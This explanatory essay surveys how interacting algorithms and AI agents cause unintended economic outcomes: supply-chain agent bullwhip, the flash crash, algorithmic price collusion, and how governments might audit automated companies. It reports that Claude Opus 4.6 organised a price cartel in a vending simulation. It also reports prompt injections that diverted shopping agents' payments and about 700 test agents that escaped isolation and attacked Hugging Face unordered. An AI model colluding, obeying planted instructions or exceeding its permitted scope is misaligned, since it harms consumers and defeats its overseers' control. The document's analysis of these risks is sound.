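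In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Older models' costs were roughly twice the students'. Without special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, were 77% lower. With better instructions, shared data and limits on spending, the best AI team cut costs by 80%. Earlier research found that experienced managers do about as well as students in this game, so the students' inexperience probably doesn't explain the gap.

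Long and colleagues played the same 25-week game 30 times with each model and kept customer demand identical in every run. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, the shop's orders varied little between runs, but the factory's varied a lot, and the differences grew over the weeks. A slightly unusual order early in the game changed every agent's stock, which changed their later orders. Long and colleagues call this *agent bullwhip*. It comes from the agents' own inconsistency, so steady customer demand doesn't prevent it.

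Long and colleagues found that asking the model for the same decision many times and using the most common answer didn't make the orders more consistent, whether they took 10 answers or 100. They concluded that the agents didn't have a stable policy for managing stock. The agents overreacted to unfilled orders and failed to account for deliveries already on the way, and asking the same model a hundred times repeated those mistakes.

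Simple limits worked better. Giving each agent a fixed budget, so that it couldn't place a huge order in response to a shortage, cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every agent the current level of customer demand cut costs by 18% and 25%, respectively. Newer models did worse with a five-week history and an analysis of its ups and downs than with the current figure alone. Training the agents on the costs of the whole chain also made them more reliable.

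*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that AI agents in the Beer Game, like people, reproduced the bullwhip effect and ordered short-sightedly, but made steadier decisions. Their steadiness is compatible with agent bullwhip, because steadier agents can still occasionally ruin a supply chain.

These experiments are mildly good news about automated supply chains, because the best agents beat people on average and inexpensive safeguards reduced their worst failures. But the four players in the game share a goal, while real suppliers seek their own profits. A wholesaler who exaggerates his needs during a shortage may get more beer but make everyone else's forecasts less accurate. The game also has only one firm at each level, so it can't show what happens when many firms make the same mistake at once.

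### Suppliers that fail together

When a hundred shops buy from one wholesaler, their ordering errors mostly cancel out if they are independent. Suppose each shop's order is typically wrong by 10 crates. The total is then typically wrong by 10 × √100, or 100 crates. If every shop uses the same software and it makes the same mistake for all of them, the total is typically wrong by 1,000 crates. Even a 10% correlation between any two shops' errors raises the typical total error from 100 crates to about 330.

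Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's explainer *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models. When two models both got a test question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are most likely to use for important work. Models from different AI companies also shared errors, so buying from several companies wouldn't remove the overlap.

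AI systems can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A manufacturer might have one model inspect a supplier's parts and another check the inspection. If both overlook the same type of crack, the manufacturer pays for a second check that makes the parts no safer, and the two reports match just as they would if the checks had worked. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement in unfamiliar situations as a warning sign, and combining AI checks with other methods, such as human review or fixed rules.

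The same reasoning applies to backup suppliers. Suppose a car company buys batteries from two firms, each of which fails to deliver in 5% of weeks. If the failures are independent, both fail in only 0.25% of weeks, or about once in eight years. If the failures have a correlation of 50%, both fail in about 2.6% of weeks, which is more than once a year. The company can't use the 60% figure for language models to work out which case it is in, because that figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, and the company needs to know how often both go wrong in the same week. The figure also comes from test questions, and batteries can arrive late for reasons unrelated to software, such as a flood or a strike. Separate factories and a stock of spare batteries would help even if both suppliers used the same model.

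Suppliers have little reason to choose different models for the car company's sake. Suppose one model causes failures in 5% of weeks and its nearest rival in 6%. Each supplier does better with the first, but the car company would do far better if one of them used the second. If the two models failed independently, it would be without batteries in only 0.3% of weeks. The car company could pay a supplier to switch if it knew which models its suppliers used and had some evidence that the models failed at different times. This would be much harder to arrange with its suppliers' suppliers, whose names it may not know.

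## What interacting algorithms have already done that nobody intended

Programs have been setting prices and trading with one another for years, and some of the results surprised even the people who deployed them. Supply chain failures caused by everyone running the same software are still mostly a forecast.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals and what people wanted from them. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways, as the AI players in the Beer Game did. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, for example when rival shops keep their prices high together.

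Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination between language models that direct cars. They trained one model on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Each rule works on its own, but together the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

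Miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals and could get worse as the agents become more capable. They also recognise that incompetence can cause failures whatever the agents' goals. Most of the oldest cases came from incompetence.

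### A $23 million book

In the simplest case, two booksellers' algorithms each set a price by multiplying the other's. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how his laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology. In April 2011, Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

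Eisen kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27% a day. At that rate, a book that starts at $135 passes $23 million in 51 days.

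Each rule makes sense against a rival whose price is fixed. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy profnath's to fill an order, so it charged enough to cover that cost and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. The two rules together caused the spiral, because prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is greater than one, and fall towards zero if it is less. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any mark-up above 0.17% by bordeebook was enough to make prices climb.

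The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day, evidently because somebody had noticed, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The episode did little harm, since readers could still buy a used copy, and a maximum price in either program would have prevented it. Under the broad definition this counts as conflict, because both sellers would have done better at a price somebody might pay. But the problem came from the lack of a check that a person would have made without thinking, rather than from the sellers' interests.

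### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints their summary.

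The crash began in E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m., the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

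The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, it had combined human traders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They soon held about 3,300 contracts. They make their money by reselling quickly, so they sold about 2,000 of the contracts between 2:41 and 2:44. All this trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

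Suppose 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 80,000, the higher volume makes the program sell 7,200, even though nobody new wants to own any. The program used volume to estimate demand, and this estimate was wrong when the fund most needed it to be right.

The price of E-Minis fell 3% in those four minutes. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%. Standing offers to buy were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

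At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, but no sale could go through. Some sellers held back, new buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 a lot of them stopped together. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether they had missed news of some disaster. Some firms came back cautiously and others left the market. For a few sell orders, the only bids left were placeholders of a penny, which market makers post to meet a duty to quote some price. Some buyers paid $100,000 a share. Most prices were back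 to normal by 3 p.m., and that evening the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-Mini trade that day and on the three days before, by more than 15,000 accounts. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts and found that these traders' buying tracked price movements in much the same way during the collapse as on the ordinary days, which suggests that their programs had not malfunctioned. Together the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers had sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers had bought, so the high-frequency traders, behaving as they normally did, could absorb only a fraction of the difference.

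The fund's share of the blame is disputed. The exchange's owner, CME Group, pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, in a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). Much of that volume, though, was the same contracts being traded back and forth, so the percentage understates the sale's importance. The sale was also the largest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position so far that year. But it doesn't explain the crash alone, since the same company had sold at least as much before without causing one.

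Hammond and colleagues list the flash crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, but not under any of their three types of failure. This seems right, because the programs had different goals, and the fund didn't gain at the fast traders' expense or work with them.

### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause had worked so well that regulators applied the idea to individual stocks. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and in September the SEC extended the rule to more stocks and some funds. But a single mistaken trade could set off one of these circuit breakers, according to *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

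The replacement, *limit up–limit down*, prevents trades outside a band around the recent price. The band is 5% either way for the most heavily traded shares and 10% for most others, and it is wider at the start and end of the day. If trading can't take place inside the band for 15 seconds, a five-minute pause follows. The band blocks the mistaken trade, and the price can still move after the pause if the share's value has really changed. The scheme began as a pilot and became permanent under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

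Pauses can also do damage when each firm stops trading on its own. The exchange's pause stopped everybody at once and gave buyers time to return, but each firm that stopped by itself left the others with fewer buyers and more reason to stop too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary, lists among the official lessons that one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but many withdrawals at the same time can create a crisis. A company that fits an emergency stop to its own AI agents could therefore make things worse for its trading partners.

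The new rules covered shares, but the next well-known case involved US government bonds, whose prices jumped and fell back within minutes on 15 October 2014. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of the "new normal".

### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

Somebody noticed the booksellers' prices because they were absurd, but programs can also raise prices by an amount that looks ordinary. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

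Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices both programs had charged in the previous round. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices. For each pair, the program kept an estimate of how much each of its 15 prices would earn in the long run, making 3,375 estimates in all. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, then adjusted that price's estimate based on the profit it made. This method is called *Q-learning*.

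In the main version, an item cost 1 to make. Two sellers who each did the best they could in a single round would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In a market with two sellers, the programs earned 85% of the possible extra profit. That share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

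High prices alone might only mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to the old price. Without anyone having written a rule for it, the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how a cartel discourages cheating. If a price cut earns a seller an extra $4 this week but costs it $2 a week for the next five, the seller loses $6 overall.

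The main objection is that this took far too long. The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months. Costs, customers and competitors would all have to stay the same throughout. A company could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble its real rivals.

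The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, gave programs enough information about demand to calculate what they would have earned at other prices. Their prices ended up close to competitive levels. A company choosing between the two designs would have an obvious reason to prefer the more profitable one, even without knowing why it earned more.

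### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence from a real market. German petrol stations have to report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so Assad and colleagues looked for stations that suddenly began to change their prices more often, in smaller steps, and more quickly in response to rivals.

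Stations that seemed to have adopted the software raised their margins (the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost) by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. If the software were simply better at estimating what drivers would pay, it should have raised margins at stations without local competitors too.

In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted a pricing program, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be a little over 2 cents. The increase started about a year after both had adopted, which is roughly what you'd expect if the programs had to learn to keep prices up.

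Hammond and colleagues classify this case as collusion, though the evidence is indirect. Assad and colleagues inferred which stations used the software, and owners who bought it may have differed in other ways. The study tries to correct for this by using each brand's adoption rate, since a head office's decision depends less on conditions at any one station. The software's speed may also have raised prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that fast software can do this even if it has learned nothing about punishment. A station whose rival matches every price cut within minutes gains few customers by cutting, so it stops cutting prices. Learning more easily explains the year's delay, but drivers pay higher prices under either mechanism.

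Competition law in Europe and the United States generally targets agreements between firms. Here there may have been no agreement, and the owners may not have known that their neighbours' software was behaving the same way.

### Language models as price setters

The objection about time doesn't apply to language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into a market much like Calvano's. In each round, a model received past prices and profits, along with its own notes from earlier rounds, and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit and didn't mention cooperating with the rival.

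Prices settled above the competitive level within 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands. They were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting the rival usually sells more. The models' written reasoning often cited avoiding a price war as a reason not to cut prices. A shopkeeper could therefore change what her customers pay by typing one harmless-looking sentence instead of another, without realising that her choice affects competition.

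This is still a small market with the same model on both sides, and real sellers face new entrants and customers who change their minds. Together with the petrol study, though, it makes the original simulation hard to dismiss as a curiosity. Several quite different methods produce prices above the competitive level, even when nobody intends it.

### Markets staffed by AI agents

By 2025, researchers could build whole markets out of agents that read, bargain and pay. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes one in which 100 agents shopped for simulated customers and 300 represented simulated businesses such as restaurants and home-repair firms. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse with realistic search. A longer list of options often left customers worse off.

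Every model tested strongly tended to accept the first offer it received. A fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. Buyers like these would reward sellers for speed and take business away from those who spent time improving their offers, although no customer in the simulation had asked for such a market.

In some runs, businesses also tried to cheat by inventing awards or planting hidden instructions for the shopper's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, but hidden instructions could divert all payments made by GPT-4o and some small open models. Models therefore seem to become less susceptible to crude tricks as they improve. The preference for first offers didn't shrink in the same way across 2025 models, and Microsoft's experiment can't show whether late-2026 models still have it.

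Andon Labs, which runs Luna's shop in San Francisco, also runs a simulation in which competing AI agents each manage a vending machine for a year and can email one another. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model, partly by organising a cartel. The model proposed common prices, such as $2.50 for standard items, and its competitors accepted. It also kept its cheap suppliers to itself and directed rivals to expensive ones.

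Weaker models had struggled to run the business at all, so greater ability made this failure possible, as Hammond and colleagues feared. The petrol stations are a clearer example, though, because Andon Labs had told its agents to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and the model sometimes wrote as though it knew it was in a simulation. If a company told its agent to obey competition law, the agent might behave differently and make less profit.

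Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has run similar experiments with real goods. In 2025, it let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first because customers talked Claude into discounts. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models and stricter procedures made the shop mostly profitable. Anthropic had also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents came from the same family of models, so they had much the same tendency to be lenient.

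In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In comparison runs, people represented by a stronger model got better prices than people represented by a weaker one, but those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. The gap comes from a difference in ability between the two sides, so better models won't remove it unless everyone has them. It would also be hard for the people who got worse prices to correct, since they had no reason to complain.

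### The Hugging Face incident

The most alarming case took place outside any market, in July 2026, when a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills at the time. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody had ordered. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents about a week after it ended and moved to contain them.

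The hundreds of agents that combined against a company without orders from anyone resemble the beginning of Critch's production web less than they first appear to, because they were nearly identical and were taking the same test. A plan that appealed to one was likely to appeal to the next, for the same reason that language models tend to share mistakes. Their 700 decisions to join are therefore closer to a single piece of evidence than to 700 independent ones.

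The agents also had nothing to compete over, so none of them lost anything when another succeeded. In an economy of rivals, a steel company's agent that helped a customer's agent break into a computer system would risk its own company's money and reputation, and could gain by reporting the plan instead. Companies that depend on each other can still conspire, as cartels do, but each member always has a reason to defect, which the agents in the test didn't have.

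The difference would be smaller if most companies rented their agents from the same few developers. A better test would check whether agents from several developers still coordinated when their owners wanted opposite results. Until somebody runs such a test, the incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate when their makers believe they can't, but weak evidence about whether competing firms' agents would.

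### Who stopped them

In nearly every case, someone outside the loop had the power and a reason to stop it. A bookseller changed a price, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in E-Minis, the stock exchanges and their industry regulator cancelled the worst share trades, and OpenAI contained its agents. How long they took depended mostly on whether anyone was watching. The booksellers' spiral could run for weeks because nobody checked it, while the Chicago exchange could halt trading without a human decision because it had written the rule in advance.

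Stopping a process doesn't always undo its effects. The exchanges cancelled only trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price, and FOW notes that many other trades stood at badly depressed prices. Someone who sold at half price that afternoon lost the money for good, even though the market as a whole returned to normal within half an hour.

The petrol stations are the exception, because nobody stopped the software during the period that Assad and colleagues studied. The owners were earning more, and drivers can't tell from a pump price whether nearby stations are competing. An unintended outcome can last much longer when it makes money for the people in charge of the programs than when it embarrasses them. But a competition authority that found the pattern could still order stations to change their software without interrupting the supply of petrol.

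These cases don't fully support the worst fears about an ascended economy. They show that ordinary programs, each doing roughly what its owner asked, can produce results that no owner chose, but not that people would be unable to reverse those results. None of these programs had become as hard to do without as the companies that grow food and generate electricity. A five-second halt in futures trading does almost no harm, whereas halting those companies would hurt people within days.

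## Whether governments could see the problem, want to act and be able to

A government would have to know that something was wrong before it halted companies that people rely on for food and electricity. It would also need a reason to side with its citizens and a way to intervene that did less damage than the companies were doing.

### What an auditor needs

Auditors check a company's payments after the fact. They pick some from its accounts, match each one to an invoice and a delivery, and ask an employee about anything odd. A fully automated company has no employee to ask, and the reason for a payment might be somewhere in a long exchange between two programs. The switch to digital currencies in Critch's production web also removes the trail of payments that auditors would normally follow.

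Many digital currencies keep a permanent public list of every payment, which is more than a tax inspector usually gets from a bank. But the list shows account numbers instead of names, and it doesn't show what each payment was for. Two companies that trade constantly could also keep a private tally and settle only the difference, so that a thousand exchanges of steel for robots appear on the list as one small transfer.

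Inspectors can detect common harms by random sampling, even when the number of transactions is very large. Suppose a firm makes a million purchases a day and 1% of them are harmful. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful purchase (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and her chance would be the same if the firm made a billion. Sampling becomes impractical when the harm is rare. If one purchase in 100,000 is harmful, she needs to check about 300,000 for the same chance of finding one. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

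The faster an economy changes, the less time anyone has to act on what auditors find. American regulators had detailed trading records of the 2010 flash crash, but they took nearly five months to publish an explanation of events that had lasted minutes. The delay did little harm because prices had recovered the same afternoon. In an economy that doubled every year, output would grow by a third during a delay that long.

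### Serving people or appeasing them

The boards in Critch's story have a harder problem, because even with complete records they couldn't tell whether their companies were serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A company might sell people cheap bread because its purpose is to serve them, or because they could shut it down if it didn't. It would behave the same way in either case for as long as people kept that power. The board would find out which kind of company it had only after people lost that power, when it would be too late to act on the answer.

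Indirect signs might include heavy spending on lobbyists or factory guards, but plenty of ordinary companies spend money on both. A board could also test how the management software behaves in a simulation where nobody could punish the company. Such a test may be unreliable, since in the vending-machine experiment Claude sometimes wrote as though it knew the business wasn't real.

People already live with a milder form of this uncertainty. Nobody knows how many bakers would sell contaminated bread if it were legal and profitable, but that doesn't matter while the law against it can be enforced. Similarly, a board that can still dismiss the software doesn't need to know the software's motives. Critch's distinction matters once the board has started to lose that power.

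### More code than people can read

Software companies already produce more work with AI than their staff can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reads before it takes effect.

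The company reached its goal in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

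If the percentages and the growth figure start from roughly the same date, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two thirds (from 39% of the original total to 3.1 × 21%, or 65%), so staff weren't reviewing less than before. But the number that no human had reviewed rose about ninefold (from 11% of the original total to 3.1 × 32%, or 99%). A manager who looked only at the official target would have missed this, because it counted changes regardless of who had read them.

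He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, though this crude measure misses hidden defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit what its engineers could spend on it, so most firms have probably changed less.

Some companies deliberately exclude humans from code review. The software company StrongDM gives its AI agents the instruction "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (quoted in Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). Other organisations, such as the free-software project Debian, require a human to review every change.

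### Auditing with AI

If AI can do a company's work, it can presumably also check that work. The inspector who needed 25 years for her 300,000 purchases could have software read them all overnight. This would help her most with rare harms, which sampling misses. The steady reversal rate in the code study is mild evidence that AI checking can work.

AI doesn't seem to have solved code reviewers' problem of keeping up with the volume yet. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, and those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. The busiest reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of the benefit. Developers did say that AI made their reviews better and faster. They found it even more helpful when their employer set aside time and resources for reviewing, or when developers had to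 check their own code before submitting it.

In the same survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as what a change was for and whether the design made sense, while 14% disagreed. A similar division of labour might suit an automated economy, with software matching the invoices while people ask what a company is for. But those people would have to trust the software's results, and the checking software might make the same mistakes as the company's own. AI also helps most when there is a clear rule to check against, and there is no such rule for distinguishing serving people from appeasing them.

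### Where a state gets its money

A government that could see the problem might have little reason to care. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages can raise its income by educating people. One that drafts its army from the population can't mistreat people too badly, since soldiers may refuse their orders.

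If a year of school costs the government $10,000 and raises the pupil's lifetime taxes by $15,000, it pays for itself. If the pupil will never have a job, the government won't recover the $10,000, and a new power station for taxable AI companies looks like a better use of the money. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes this argument about schools in general. Parents would still want human teachers, but whoever controlled the money would have no financial reason to provide them. Carvalho expects that elites who no longer needed a productive population would want to undo reforms such as public education.

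The book's title refers to the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor citizens and bad governments. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly off income from such resources a *rentier state*. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of it in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from company taxes in ordinary countries rose towards figures like these, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

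Elected governments have a reason to look after people who bring in no money. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and mostly no longer work, yet few politicians dare to cut pensions, because pensioners vote. The argument therefore also requires votes to lose some of their force. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if elections continued, because politicians might rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws, and automated police could stop protests before they grew large enough to matter. This is possible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the change in revenue.

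### What oil did to governments

Oil states have responded to easy money very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from that decade on. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

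Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they feel threatened by them, because they want to stay in power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. Their explanation makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a rebellion and so less reason to spend as Oman did.

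The wider evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But comparing countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only around the end of the 1970s, after many governments had taken over oil industries whose profits had gone to foreign companies.

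Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* also considers whether the political curse exists only at certain times or places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway, the usual example, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

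Taken at face value, this record is fairly reassuring for established democracies, but it doesn't cover the worst case, because no country has yet had a government that could do without its citizens' labour altogether. Norwegians still work and pay tax on their wages, and even the harshest oil state needs people to guard its rulers.

The Norwegian case suggests that timing matters. A country that decides how to share AI profits while its voters still work and pay taxes is in roughly Norway's position, and one that waits until they do neither would be closer to Equatorial Guinea's. If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money also matters. A small country whose AI services all come from foreign companies might collect too little tax to become a rentier state, but it would also have little to share.

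### How money, culture and government affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lose influence over the economy could regain it through politics, because the connections between the economy, the state and culture can spread harm as well as correct it. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its profits to influence smoking laws and public opinion about smoking. AI companies could do the same to protect automation, and the favourable laws would bring them more profit to spend on influence.

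Whether such a loop runs out of control depends on how much more profit each extra dollar of profit brings in. If each dollar pays for influence that brings in another 50 cents, the total gain stops at $2. If it brings in $1.10, the gain keeps growing until something else stops it, as the two booksellers' prices did. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate this return, and it would be hard to measure. Tobacco suggests that it needn't stay above a dollar forever. The industry eventually lost the argument, though it took half a century even with deaths that doctors could count. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s.

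Culture affects whether people would object. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideas used to be limited because they spread through people, and communities that adopted them tended to decline. AI systems that write and recommend most of what people read could keep such ideas in circulation even if they harmed readers. Citizens who got their news, advice and much of their companionship from AI systems might also find restricting those systems strange or cruel. Some people already campaign to make romantic attachments to AI more acceptable.

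A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. It seems a good reason to protect the income from whoever holds office, but not to refuse it, since people without any income would have even less influence over their government.

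### Companies with no human in charge

The law also affects what a government can do, because a court can punish or restrain a company only if somebody can be held responsible for it. Companies are *legal persons*, which means they can own property, sign contracts and sue in their own names. An AI system that controlled a company could therefore use these rights without having any of its own.

In the 2010s, the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might arrange this. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC), a type of American company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. She writes an agreement that commits the company to follow a certain program's output, gives the company some money, and resigns as its only member. The program then controls a company that nobody owns. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for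 some time, often 90 days, but two such companies might avoid this by owning each other, which would make them a legal version of Alexander's closed loop.

Bayern's scheme depends on a reading of the statutes that a judge might reject. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted in 2018 that algorithms could control companies, and thought governments would struggle to prevent it. A founder can choose the state or country with the most permissive rules, and places that earn fees from registering companies have a reason to be permissive.

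Officials seem unsure what the law allows. In a July 2026 Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, John Nay, who runs a legal AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, cite Nay's earlier argument that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company. Yet according to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told a state commission that an AI probably couldn't start an LLC in Delaware, because the rules call for human involvement at various points. The two statements are compatible, since a person could start the company and then let the software run it.

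Wyoming has let decentralised autonomous organisations register as LLCs since 2021, and a 2024 state law recognises non-profit ones with at least 100 members. But these organisations still have members who can vote.

### Delaware's proposal

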